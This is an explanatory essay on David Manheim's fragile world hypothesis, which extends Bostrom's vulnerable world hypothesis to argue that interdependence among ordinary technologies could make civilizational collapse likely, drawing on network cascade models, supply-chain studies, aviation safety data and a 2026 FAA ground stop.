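# The Fragile World Hypothesis: David Manheim on complexity, fragility and existential risk

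## What the hypothesis claims and how it extends Bostrom's vulnerable world

The fragile world hypothesis is the claim that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, civilization will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is nearly certain. This fragility comes from ordinary, useful technologies growing dependent on one another, so no single invention has to be dangerous. David Manheim, a public policy researcher who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, proposed the hypothesis in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), a paper in the journal *Futures*.

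Manheim's argument uses three terms from the study of large disasters. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss judged comparably bad. People can dispute what counts as such a loss, and Greaves (2023) surveys several rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life worldwide, whether or not people later recover. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, use the death of 10% of humanity as a rough threshold. A systemic risk is a risk that the failure of one part will spread through its connections and bring down the whole system, whatever the scale of the damage. A chain of bank failures is a systemic risk that few people would call existential. Manheim argues that systemic risk could grow until it is catastrophic, and perhaps existential.

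### Bostrom's urn

Manheim offers his hypothesis as an addendum to one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery, instead of kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A few hundred people bent on destruction could then have ruined a few hundred cities.

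Informally, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. Bostrom's precise version is broader. He proposes that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is roughly the world's current condition. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People and states have a wide range of motives, mostly self-interested, and a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

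He then sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

- **Type-1 ("easy nukes"):** a technology makes mass destruction so easy that a few ill-disposed people or small groups can bring about devastation.
- **Type-2a ("safe first strike"):** powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have incentives to do it.
- **Type-2b ("worse global warming"):** a great many actors each have a reason to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
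- **Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"):** a technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people go ahead with it and cause devastation by accident.

By "devastation", Bostrom means an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Both are well short of extinction. Manheim describes Bostrom's hypothesis as being about a technology that leads to extinction by default, which is stronger than what Bostrom wrote, and he sets no threshold for "complete collapse". The difference matters because a sound argument for a decade-long economic collapse might be far from sufficient to establish the end of civilization.

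### A robot instead of an urn

Bostrom's urn metaphor treats each invention separately. A ball's colour doesn't depend on the other balls, so five hundred white balls together are as harmless as one. Bostrom acknowledges that the metaphor is crude and suggests refinements, such as elastic bands between the balls so that drawing one invention pulls out others, but even then white balls are harmless in any number.

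Manheim replaces Bostrom's urn with an explore/exploit problem, a standard puzzle in probability theory and machine learning. A gambler with a limited number of coins faces a row of slot machines whose payouts he does not know. Each coin he uses to try a new machine (exploring) cannot go into the best machine he has found so far (exploiting). A cautious gambler may settle for a machine that pays 2:1 a little more than half the time, while a bolder one may waste his coins or find a machine that pays 50:1 a quarter of the time. The best strategy is notoriously hard to work out, and Manheim recounts that Allied analysts in the Second World War suggested passing the problem to the Axis to waste its time too.

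The gambler can only lose money, so Manheim moves on to a robot in a dangerous landscape. The robot stands for civilization, and the rewards scattered about are new technologies. Some places hide traps that would destroy the robot, which correspond to black balls. Too much caution would forgo most of the benefit humanity could ever have had, while too much boldness would lead the robot into a trap. Bostrom proposes, among other things, "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. In Manheim's landscape, this means fencing off the ground most likely to hold traps.

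Even without traps, the robot can dig too deep, or shift so much earth that its next step sets off an avalanche. This illustrates the fifth possibility Manheim adds to Bostrom's four types, in which white and gray balls accumulate until civilization collapses by default, unless strong forces counteract this. Inspecting the rewards one by one would not reveal the danger, because it comes from the state of the ground. A proof that no black ball exists would therefore refute Bostrom's informal hypothesis but not his precise one, since a "set of capabilities" can be deadly even if no single capability is.

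It is debatable whether this needs its own number in Bostrom's typology. Type-2b already covers crowds of people who each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, and Manheim likens fragility to pollution in Bostrom's climate example. The best case for a separate category is that the individual contributions need not be harmful in themselves. A tonne of carbon dioxide adds some warming whatever else people build, but a new dependency between two systems may do no harm until a third system comes to rely on both. The robot example shows how harmless steps could add up to a disaster, but it gives no reason to think that they do. For that, Manheim needs the arguments about real technologies that make up the rest of his paper.

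### Schmachtenberger's two sources

Manheim credits Daniel Schmachtenberger, citing a conversation with Daniel Thorson on the *Emerge Podcast*, with the view that human-made existential risk has two sources. Schmachtenberger sets them out in *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, on the website Civilization Emerging. The first is rivalry, in which people play win-lose games with exponentially more powerful technology until the games destroy them. Manheim matches this with Bostrom's scenarios. The second is a built world that displaces the living systems it depends on and becomes increasingly fragile and interconnected until it collapses. Manheim's paper develops this second source but concentrates on engineered systems and leaves aside most of Schmachtenberger's ecological concerns.

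Schmachtenberger and Manheim use the word "complex" differently. Schmachtenberger calls the built world "complicated" and keeps "complex" for systems that organize and repair themselves, like the biosphere, while Manheim calls both complex. Arnscheidt and colleagues also separate the two words. They call a jet engine complicated because one can largely understand it from its parts, but they count the global economy and its infrastructure as complex because their behaviour emerges from interactions. By that definition, Manheim is right to call systems-of-systems (separately built systems that depend on one another) complex, even where each component is only complicated.

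Schmachtenberger is also much surer of the outcome than Manheim. He writes that any civilization that fails to deal with both sources "will inexorably self-terminate", whereas Manheim presents a hypothesis and lists assumptions that could be false.

### The wording of 2018 and of 2020

Manheim first stated the hypothesis in a December 2018 draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, when Bostrom's paper was also still a manuscript. Manheim (2018) predicted that fragility would rise until "ever-smaller shocks", of the kind that can cause partial failures, were increasingly likely to cause complete collapse, and that the probability of such shocks would approach certainty. In the published paper, he dropped the ever-smaller shocks from this prediction and wrote that fragility rises until "the possibility of a shock sufficient for complete collapse approaches certainty".

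The draft said the threshold for collapse was falling, so that even if storms, wars and software faults stayed the same as before, an ordinary one would eventually be enough. Schmachtenberger makes nearly the same point in an overview of risks on Civilization Emerging, where he writes that present fragility "radically lowers the minimum necessary energy threshold" for collapse. Researchers could test this by checking whether shocks of a given size do more damage and spread further as the decades pass. The published sentence loses this specific claim and is harder to check, because it would also be true if the threshold stayed fixed and shocks grew, provided fragility was rising too. Manheim gives no reason for the change.

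Both versions are also much stronger than the claim that most of Manheim's evidence supports, which is that fragility from technological complexity poses a serious and growing risk of global catastrophe. He asserts this modest claim in his conclusion, but he offers the stronger claim, that collapse becomes inevitable if development continues, as a hypothesis. He thinks the danger is "likely not yet critical". By his own account, the stronger claim fails if any one of three assumptions about future technology and resources is false, and failures amount to collapse only if three further preconditions are met. One can accept the modest claim and reject the stronger one.

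### What "approaches certainty" requires

The strong claim has another weakness, which Manheim does not discuss. It takes a little arithmetic to see; the calculation is not his, and the numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Let h(t) be the probability that civilization collapses completely in year t, given that it has survived until then. The probability that it survives T years is the product

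S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

If the risk of collapse is a constant 0.1% a year, civilization has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Collapse approaches certainty over time even though fragility never rises, and the same is true of any constant risk above zero. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the annual risk of human extinction from natural events is below 1 in 870,000. A constant risk of 1 in 870,000 would still make extinction more likely than not within about 600,000 years.

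Lasting survival requires the yearly risks to fall fast enough that their sum is finite. Four paths that all start from 0.1% a year show why it matters how fast the risk falls.

| Path of the yearly risk | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every century, up to 100% | about 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stays constant | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
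| Falls slowly, as 0.1/(100 + t) | 79% | 63% | 0% |
| Halves every century | 87% | 87% | 87% |

Rising fragility therefore affects when collapse comes. With a constant risk, collapse becomes more likely than not after about 690 years; if the risk doubles every century, this happens after about 250. Over an indefinite future, though, collapse becomes almost certain in both cases. If "approaches certainty" refers to the whole future, the phrase is true of almost any persistent risk, and fragility adds little to the claim. If it means that the risk within a single year or decade climbs towards 100%, the claim depends entirely on fragility, and Manheim needs far more evidence than a list of plausible trends.

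Anyone who expects civilization to last, including Manheim's critics, has to believe that the risk from fragility will shrink quickly and keep shrinking. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive the same finite-sum condition in continuous time and suggest why the world might meet it. As people grow richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and their future is worth more, so they will pay more for safety. Risk might then rise for a while before falling. However, their model has a planner who sets policy for everyone, whereas Manheim is worried about firms and states that each bear only part of the losses when they fail. Wealth alone does not give such actors a reason to pay for everyone else's safety.

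### Remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, narrow the range of people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, and establish effective global governance. He doubts the first two as general solutions and relies mainly on the other two. As an extreme example of policing, he describes a world where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software scans the feed for signs of an attack.

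Manheim argues that neither that surveillance nor making people's motives more alike would help against fragility. People can make a society more fragile without breaking the law or wishing anyone harm, as when a manager drops a backup supplier to save money. This makes it somewhat harder to accept Manheim's description of the fragile world as a subclass of Bostrom's vulnerable worlds, since a society with perfect policing and uniformly peaceful citizens would lack two of the three features of the semi-anarchic condition but could be as fragile as before.

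Manheim thinks that restricting technology and governing it globally could plausibly reduce both kinds of risk a great deal. This looks too hopeful about restriction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if danger comes from the technologies already in use, a permanent halt keeps the risk constant at a positive level, as in the constant row of the table. A halt does more good when each new discovery carries its own one-off risk, which fits a black ball better than it fits accumulated dependence. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the risk-minimizing rate of technological growth is typically positive. Global governance could itself increase fragility, because a world government could become a single point of failure, as Bostrom warns.

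Manheim asks research funders to invest explicitly in technologies that promote resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep or regain essential functions. For other research, he wants them to think harder about how a technology might fail and how its failure would affect the systems around it. In the 2018 draft, he had already asked funders to weigh risks, benefits and the wider set of technologies under development. Manheim says his conclusions are strikingly different from Bostrom's, and on policing they are, but his funding proposal is close to differential technological development, with resilience as the thing to speed up. He also recommends cheap efforts to find and reduce existing fragility. He leaves open how much money any of this should take from work on other catastrophic risks.

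## Why interdependent technologies may fail more often

Manheim begins his case for rising fragility with the example of farming. The most efficient farms once needed a family to run them, a blacksmith to make horseshoes and ploughs, and draft animals to pull the ploughs. Losing any of these would eventually have stopped the work. But the inputs were few and had substitutes, and trouble on one farm rarely meant trouble on the next, so a farmer could often borrow from a neighbour.

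A modern farm relies on satellite positioning, computer chips and the factories that make them, and remote servers that analyse its field data, as well as lenders, regulators and skilled machine operators. If the servers go down, a corn farm with computer-controlled irrigation may be unable to water its crop. A dairy that no longer keeps its stock records on paper may not know what feed it has or usually orders.

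### Counting the essential parts

The simplest model in Manheim's paper is a system that needs every one of its N parts. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others, the system survives only when all the parts do, so its probability of failure is

1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ) = 1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − F_N).

The formula is Manheim's, but the numbers here are illustrative. If each part has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, a farm with 3 essential parts has a 1 − 0.99³ chance of failing that year, or about 3%. With 100 essential parts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though each part is just as reliable as before.

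If each of the 100 parts has an independent backup that also fails 1% of the time, a part and its backup fail together with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The whole system then fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%, which makes the complicated farm safer than the simple one. Better parts would also help. Even without backups, 100 parts that each failed 0.03% of the time would match the simple farm's 3% failure rate.

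The formula therefore implies fragility only where parts are essential and lack substitutes, and where their reliability improves too slowly to offset their growing number. The 1% figure also assumes that nothing disables a part and its backup together. A farm that uses many technologies may not meet these conditions. For example, a driver can still steer a tractor by hand when satellite guidance fails, though less efficiently. Manheim worries that such fallbacks disappear once nobody uses them.

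### Networks that depend on each other

The formula leaves out the possibility that one failure causes another. For that, Manheim cites a model that the journal *Nature* published in 2010. In an earlier version, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, imagine a network of power stations and a network of computers. Each station needs one particular computer to control it, and that computer needs the same station for electricity. Within each network, the links are random. A cascade then runs as follows:

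1. A random share of the power stations fails.
2. The remaining power network breaks into clusters, and only stations in the largest cluster keep working.
3. Every computer whose station has failed stops too. This breaks up the computer network, and computers outside its largest cluster also stop.
4. Stations that relied on those computers fail, and the damage passes back and forth until no more nodes drop out.

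A single random network whose nodes have k links on average loses its large working cluster when the surviving share of nodes falls below 1/k. For two coupled networks, the threshold is 2.4554/k. With an average of four links per node, the single network keeps this cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes, while the coupled pair collapses after losing about 39%.

The pair also collapses more suddenly. A single network's working cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing as damage increases, whereas the coupled pair still has about 31% of its nodes working just before the threshold, and slightly more damage leaves none. The same equations imply that a loss of 40% would leave about 53% of a single network's nodes working, but none of the coupled pair's.

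A single network with a few highly connected hubs withstands random failures well, because most failures miss the hubs. Coupling two networks can reverse this standard result. If each hub depends on a random node in the second network, the failure of a poorly connected node can bring down a hub. Buldyrev and colleagues find that, for a given average number of links per node, coupled networks are more vulnerable when links are distributed more unequally among nodes.

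In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010) apply the model to a map of Italy, which had a countrywide blackout in September 2003. In their simulation, the failure of one power station spreads until more than half the system is out. This illustrates the mechanism but does not reconstruct the blackout, because they assume that each communication server depends on the nearest power station and do not account for emergency power.

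The model fits Manheim's 2018 wording, in which ever-smaller shocks become sufficient for collapse. It gives much less support to claims about how often collapse happens, because a random failure of 39% of all nodes is an enormous shock and the model doesn't estimate how likely such a shock is.

Real systems are rarely so completely interdependent. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) model networks in which some nodes can work alone, like a server with its own generator. Collapse is gradual only when dependence is quite weak, and even then failures still spread between the networks. In one exactly solved case, every computer needs a station, and collapse is gradual only if fewer than about 21% of the stations need a computer.

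Geography makes interdependent networks more fragile. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) covers pairs of networks laid out as square grids, where nodes link only to their neighbours. Any dependence between two such networks makes the collapse abrupt. Pipes and power lines are arguably closer to this layout than to random links, so a modest number of generators might help less than the random model suggests.

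| Layout | Dependence between the networks | Initial loss that causes collapse | Form of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, four links per node | None | 75% | Gradual |
| Random, four links per node | All computers need a station; 21% of stations need a computer | 54% | On the border between gradual and abrupt |
| Random, four links per node | Complete | 39% | Abrupt |
| Square grid | None | 41% | Gradual |
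| Square grid | Complete | 17% | Abrupt |

Connections can also protect a network. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht model overloads as a "sandpile". Grains of sand, which stand for load, fall on random nodes. When a node holds more than it can bear, it topples and sheds its sand onto its neighbours, which may topple in turn. With two networks, raising the share of nodes linked to the other network from 0.05% to 7.5% made a cascade through more than half of one network 70% less likely, because the other network absorbed excess load. Adding many more links made such cascades more likely again.

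Manheim writes that more complex analyses "show the same trend" as his formula. That is true of Buldyrev's model but not of the sandpile model, because links do different things in the two. In Buldyrev's model, a link between networks is a dependency, so a node that loses its partner fails, while in the sandpile model a link is an extra route for load. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (2011) points out that real networks often have both kinds of link, so counting connections is a poor way to measure fragility.

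The sandpile results still fit Manheim's argument in one respect. Extra links also add capacity, which brings more load that can feed a cascade. Brummitt and colleagues found that when each network connects to others to limit its own large cascades, the largest cascades across the whole system can grow. Two grid operators could both act sensibly for their own grids and still leave their region more exposed to a very large blackout.

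### What has to stay true

These models describe systems as they are. Fragility will keep rising only if technology develops in a particular way, which Manheim sets out in three assumptions that his hypothesis requires.

Manheim first assumes that at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport, will keep trading resilience for efficiency. This is a modest assumption, because one such system is enough, while refuting it would require robust technologies to prevail in every critical system. He accepts that some inventions, such as distributed fault-tolerant computing, improve both qualities. He asserts that most new technologies sacrifice resilience for efficiency, but doesn't measure how many do.

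Manheim also assumes that economic growth will not produce enough abundance to make robustness cheap. In the engineer Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia" scenario, resources outgrow demand and people can easily afford spare capacity. In a scenario by the economist Robin Hanson, simulated human minds compete so intensely that they use up the surplus. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that richer people will pay more for safety weakens Manheim's assumption, because societies might start buying robustness long before they reach general abundance.

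The remaining assumption, which Manheim considers particularly critical, is that fragility will stay hard to detect, so at least some failures will come as a surprise. If engineers could foresee how a system would fail, they could install a specific backup for each weakness instead of building general resilience. Manheim notes that formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software, could perhaps help by guaranteeing limits on how far systems depend on one another.

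### Faults nobody planned for

Computer networks seem to be a counterexample, because they keep working even though their components fail constantly. Manheim replies that engineers planned for those particular faults. A storage system that keeps copies of its data on several disks, for example, will survive the loss of one. Designers also save money on resilience by buying only as many backups as they need to reach a target level of reliability. The system can then handle the failures they planned for but may have no backup for others.

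American air traffic control had a failure of this kind on 13 November 2026. L3Harris, a contractor for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was installing a router at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. Lars Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that a flood of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds destabilized the network's ageing equipment. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres had intermittent trouble with radar and communications, at times on both their primary and backup lines. The FAA stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. A second line protects well against a cut cable, but much less well against a flood of messages that spreads through the whole network.

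L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. In a statement quoted in *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026), the company said this had come to light despite "years of exhaustive technical analysis, testing and qualification". Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new router, replied that the device had performed exactly as configured. Both companies have an interest in the explanation, but both accounts could be true, since each device could have worked as designed while the combination failed.

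Crutchfield (2020), in *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, argues that this is typical. In his view, fragility stays hidden because it emerges from interactions between components, so testing them separately will not reveal it. His clearest examples come from finance. Investors bought portfolio insurance to limit their losses, but in October 1987 its automatic selling helped turn a fall in share prices into a worldwide crash. Such instruments relied on risks being statistically independent, much as the backups in the 100-part farm do.

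Hidden fragility can sometimes be detected, though. Technicians had tried and failed to install the El Dorado router on 21 October, and the FAA's administrator told Congress that the installer "forced it through" on 13 November. A misconfigured router had caused an earlier FAA outage in 2009 that delayed 820 flights. People had some warning, even if they could not have predicted the scale of the failure. Crutchfield himself thinks complex systems often fluctuate more wildly before a sudden change. If engineers learned to read such signals reliably, that would weaken the assumption Manheim relies on most.

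People can also make up for the weaknesses of machines, so Manheim thinks assessments should cover the sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people and organizations that run it. A dairy whose software has failed can still feed its cows if someone remembers the quantities, but automation may remove that person. Manheim cites Richard Danzig's report *Technology Roulette* (2018), which argues that competitors push humans out of the loop because waiting for them is too great a disadvantage. Danzig was writing about rival militaries, however, and a dairy farmer is under less pressure to react within seconds. The FAA's outage also shows that people can contribute to failures as well as contain them, since a technician went ahead with a doubtful installation and officials then stopped the flights.

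### Ecosystems and markets

Forests and lakes are complex too, but many of them recover from fires, droughts and disease without anyone having planned it. Manheim explains how they differ from technological systems with a distinction drawn by the ecologist C. S. Holling. Engineering resilience is how quickly a system returns to normal after a disturbance. Ecological resilience is how much disturbance it can absorb before it becomes a different kind of system. A power grid that corrects small dips in voltage within a second has high engineering resilience, but it could still black out if it lost two large lines at once.

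Manheim attributes ecological resilience to diversity. Several species may pollinate the same plants, and a disease that kills one will probably spare another. Engineers, by contrast, usually back up a machine with a nearly identical one, which is likely to share its weaknesses. Programmers go further and merge pieces of code that do the same job. This is considered good practice because it makes software easier to maintain, but it exposes everything that uses the merged code to the same bugs. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program independently, but few organizations use this method.

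The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Crutchfield finds hidden fragility in nature too, such as insects destroying forests on a large scale. There is also a selection effect, which Manheim does not discuss. The ecosystems that biologists can study today are the ones that lasted, while most of the technologies he worries about are a few decades old.

Manheim doubts that markets evolve towards resilience, although competing firms could supply the missing diversity by filling the same economic niche in different ways. He cites theoretical work by the economist Clem Tisdell, and adds that global markets are consolidating and that firms often collaborate where they might have competed. The large banks of 2007 had many lines of business, yet their size and complexity spread risk through the financial system instead of containing it. This is a good reason not to rely on competition alone,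 but it does not show that markets generally reduce resilience. Customers who have lived through a shortage will sometimes pay for a second supplier.

### The record of commercial aviation

The risk of dying on a flight has fallen steeply since the 1960s, even though aircraft and the networks that guide them have become far more complex. This counts against the idea that complexity generally makes technology more fragile, since Crutchfield lists air transport among his fragile systems. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives worldwide figures from Arnold Barnett, an MIT air safety statistician, and his co-author Jan Reig Torra.

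| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk per boarding fell by a factor of about 39 in half a century. The numbers for single years vary widely because a few crashes dominate them. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), the airlines' trade body, counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, up from 244 in 2024. According to ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*, two accidents accounted for over 77% of the 2025 deaths.

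Barnett suggests that the improvement came from technology such as collision-avoidance systems, from extensive training, and from the work of regulators and accident investigators. Differences between countries support the emphasis on institutions. From 2018 to 2022, the death rate per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the countries with the weakest safety records as in those with the strongest, although airlines everywhere buy most of their large aircraft from the same few manufacturers.

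This record refutes any general rule that more complex technology is more dangerous, but not Manheim's hypothesis, which requires only that one critical system keep getting more fragile. He could also reply that aviation is an unusually favourable case. Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025, so weaknesses show up often, and investigators study the accidents and pass on what they learn. The combination of farming, power, finance and communications has no comparable investigators. Nobody designed it as a whole, and people cannot improve it by studying repeated collapses. Manheim says that engineers manage the problems when they design systems together, and that the trouble comes from joining systems built separately.

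That reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to the danger from complexity that nobody monitors. Governments could respond by investigating failures that spread from one industry to another, as they already investigate air crashes. The reply also makes the claim harder to test, because the systems that worry Manheim most have the fewest failures to count.

Deaths per boarding are an imperfect test because they don't measure interruptions in service. Manheim's farms fail when a service stops, but a grounded aircraft is very safe. According to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* page, the agency halted flights in November 2026 "out of an abundance of caution" and counted about 12,462 cancellations, not all of them caused directly by the halt. Air travel can therefore become safer for passengers while its service becomes easier to interrupt. It is unclear whether this has happened, because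 the stop was only the third nationwide one in 25 years, which is too few to show a trend.

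## How failures could grow into irreversible collapse

A system can fail often without ever being lost, provided that people can repair or replace it. Manheim therefore adds three preconditions for fragility to threaten civilization as a whole:

- **No simpler substitute:** people come to rely on complex systems that they cannot swap for simpler ones, either because other technologies now depend on them or because no alternative exists.
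- **Rare failures:** systems fail so seldom that people can build them up far beyond what they could maintain or replace.
- **Failures that spread or coincide:** one failure sets off others in a chain, or many systems fail together because they rely on the same thing.

Manheim describes these three claims as uncertain, with some evidence for each. Collapse requires all three to be true. If each were 70% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all three being true would be about 34%, although he thinks they reinforce one another.

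### Path dependence

Path dependence means past choices limit present ones, so a system cannot simply return to an earlier form. Farms discard old equipment, and old techniques disappear when the workers who knew them leave. Manheim finds the same problem in software. An old program may run on a new computer only through an emulator, which is modern software. The old operating system has no drivers for new hardware, and manufacturers scrapped the production lines for the old hardware long ago.

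In the 2018 draft, Manheim imagines a network that cannot restart. Its transmission protocol needs its routing protocol, but engineers need the transmission protocol to set up the routing. The network could start originally only because earlier versions lacked this circular dependence. To revive it, engineers would have to reinstall an earlier version at every site, without a working network to send it over. They could mail copies, as long as the postal and telephone systems did not rely on the same network. Manheim adds that he is not sure the example is untrue of today's international communications.

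Whether a loss is irreversible depends largely on whether people can get a working replacement, not necessarily the old system, before their reserves run out. A city cut off from car factories could manage for years with the cars it has, while a city without water pumps would be in trouble within days. Manheim's examples show that going back is hard, but he doesn't compare how long a replacement would take with how long people could wait for it.

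### Complexity overhang

Security flaws in critical software often survive for years, through many versions. By the time someone finds one, the last version without it may be obsolete. Manheim infers that a system might not fail until it is "4 or 5 steps" past the point where it was safe, when nobody could restore the earlier versions in time. After one step, going back would be difficult but still possible. His 2018 draft calls this hidden build-up a "complexity overhang".

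Safety work can make the overhang worse. When firms fix many small faults, small failures become rarer. But Manheim points out that small failures prompt engineers to look for weaknesses and funders to pay for repairs. Without them, systems grow more complex and more closely connected, and the next failure is larger. A moderate investment in safety could therefore be dangerous. The risk theorist Nassim Taleb has given similar warnings about suppressed volatility.

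This makes the hypothesis hard to test. Frequent failures would suggest fragility and rare ones an overhang, so almost any record could seem to confirm it. A fair test has to measure the size of failures as well as their number. Suppose an industry has ten failures a decade that cost $1 billion each, and after investing in safety it has only two a decade. If those two cost $20 billion each, total losses rise from $10 billion to $40 billion, which supports Manheim. If they cost $3 billion each, losses fall to $6 billion, which counts against him.

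The best evidence against an overhang would be a long record from several critical systems showing that, as they grew more complex, failures became rarer and the worst failures did not become more severe. Collecting it would take decades, because a few extreme events account for most of the damage. Drills would test for path dependence sooner. If operators switched a system off every few years and could restore the service by other means just as quickly each time, its users would not be losing the ability to do without it.

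### Resilience as a public good

Engineers can always make a system safer, but at some point the extra safety isn't worth its cost to the firm. Manheim argues that firms stop adding safety too early because a firm can lose no more than its own value. For example, a firm might be worth $100 million, while its failure would cost other people a further $900 million. A measure that cuts its yearly chance of failing by one percentage point is then worth $10 million a year to society but only $1 million to the owners. If the measure costs $3 million a year, they will not buy it. Resilience is in this sense a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay, so they pay for too little of it. Contracts and fines can shift some of the outside losses back to the firm, but a bankrupt firm cannot pay $900 million.

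Economists have reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, imagine that every firm needs m essential inputs and has n potential suppliers for each. Each supply relationship works with probability x, its "strength", and otherwise fails because of a strike, a lost shipment or a misunderstanding. If a share r of suppliers can produce, a given supplier both produces and delivers with probability xr. The firm needs at least one success for every input, so the probability that it can produce is

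(1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ.

In a very long supply chain, a firm is in the same position as its suppliers, so this probability must equal r. Below a certain strength, the only solution is r = 0, and production stops everywhere. The table gives the equation's solutions for four small cases; the calculations are not from the paper.

| Essential inputs | Potential suppliers of each | Strength below which production stops | Firms still producing just above it |
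|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 84% | 79% |
| 3 | 2 | 90% | 88% |
| 2 | 3 | 65% | 68% |
| 3 | 3 | 73% | 79% |

In the first case, a fall in strength from 85% to 84% reduces the share of working firms from about 86% to zero. Adding a third essential input raises the threshold, as Manheim would expect, but adding a third supplier for each input lowers it by more.

Firms in the model choose how much to spend on strengthening their supply relationships. When suppliers are very reliable, a firm can free-ride and spend little, since it needs only one working supplier per input. Elliott and colleagues find that highly productive networks nevertheless stay away from the threshold, while in very unproductive ones no firm invests and production fails. In a range of networks between these extremes, firms' sensible individual choices leave the whole network at the edge of what the economists call a "precipice".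 A central planner would never stop there, because a little more spending would bring an enormous gain. Firms may stay there even if they know a shock is possible.

Such a network withstands accidents at individual firms well but collapses if, for example, credit becomes slightly harder to get for all firms. This fits Manheim's 2018 claim about ever-smaller shocks better than the blackout models do. It doesn't support his claim that fragility keeps rising, since higher productivity moves a network away from the precipice. The precipice also disappears if firms can buy on an open market from any supplier able to produce, or if they need only one specialized input.

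### Failures with a shared cause

Manheim concedes that independent failures would probably not destroy civilization. Individual large systems fail often enough to keep an overhang from building up, and several are extremely unlikely to fail together by chance. Collapse would therefore be inevitable only if failures became larger or more correlated.

Correlated failures can make backups much less effective, as in the farm with 100 essential parts. With an independent backup for each part, the farm fails about 1% of the time. If a tenth of each part's failures also disable its backup, perhaps because both run the same software, a part and its backup fail together about 0.11% of the time instead of 0.01%. The farm then fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9989¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. A backup with a different design would help much more than a third copy of every part, which would only reduce the farm's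 failure rate to about 9.5% if the same fault disabled it too.

Firms often don't know that they share a weak point. Manheim recounts that carmakers had tried to reduce their supply-chain risks, but when the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut a single factory, they discovered that all their metallic-paint suppliers had bought pigment from it. He also cites research on consumer-goods, health-care and manufacturing firms, which found that 12% to 13% of their direct suppliers depended on the same second-tier suppliers. Even competitors with separate suppliers can have the same weakness if they use the same method. The Spectre security flaws affected all processors that save time by guessing which instructions will come next and carrying them out early.

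These cases show that correlated failures happen, but not that they could make an economy collapse. A carmaker that can't get one pigment can still sell cars in other colours. A 12% overlap is alarming only if the shared suppliers make something essential.

In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021), Diem, Borsos and colleagues come closer to measuring this. They used value-added tax records to map who supplied whom among 91,595 Hungarian companies in 2017, then simulated each company's failure. They assumed that manufacturers and other physical producers cannot work without their physical inputs, while service firms lose output only gradually. In the simulations, 32 companies each put about 23% of national output at risk, while 99.8% each affected less than 1%.

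About two-thirds of the 32 riskiest firms form a core so interdependent that if one fails, they all do. The rest, some of them small, supply that core. Diem and colleagues suggest that a second supplier for the same input would make several of these small firms much less dangerous. The remedy may therefore be fairly cheap, if governments can find the right firms. But the list changes quickly, and only 20 of the 32 riskiest firms in 2016 were still among the riskiest in 2017.

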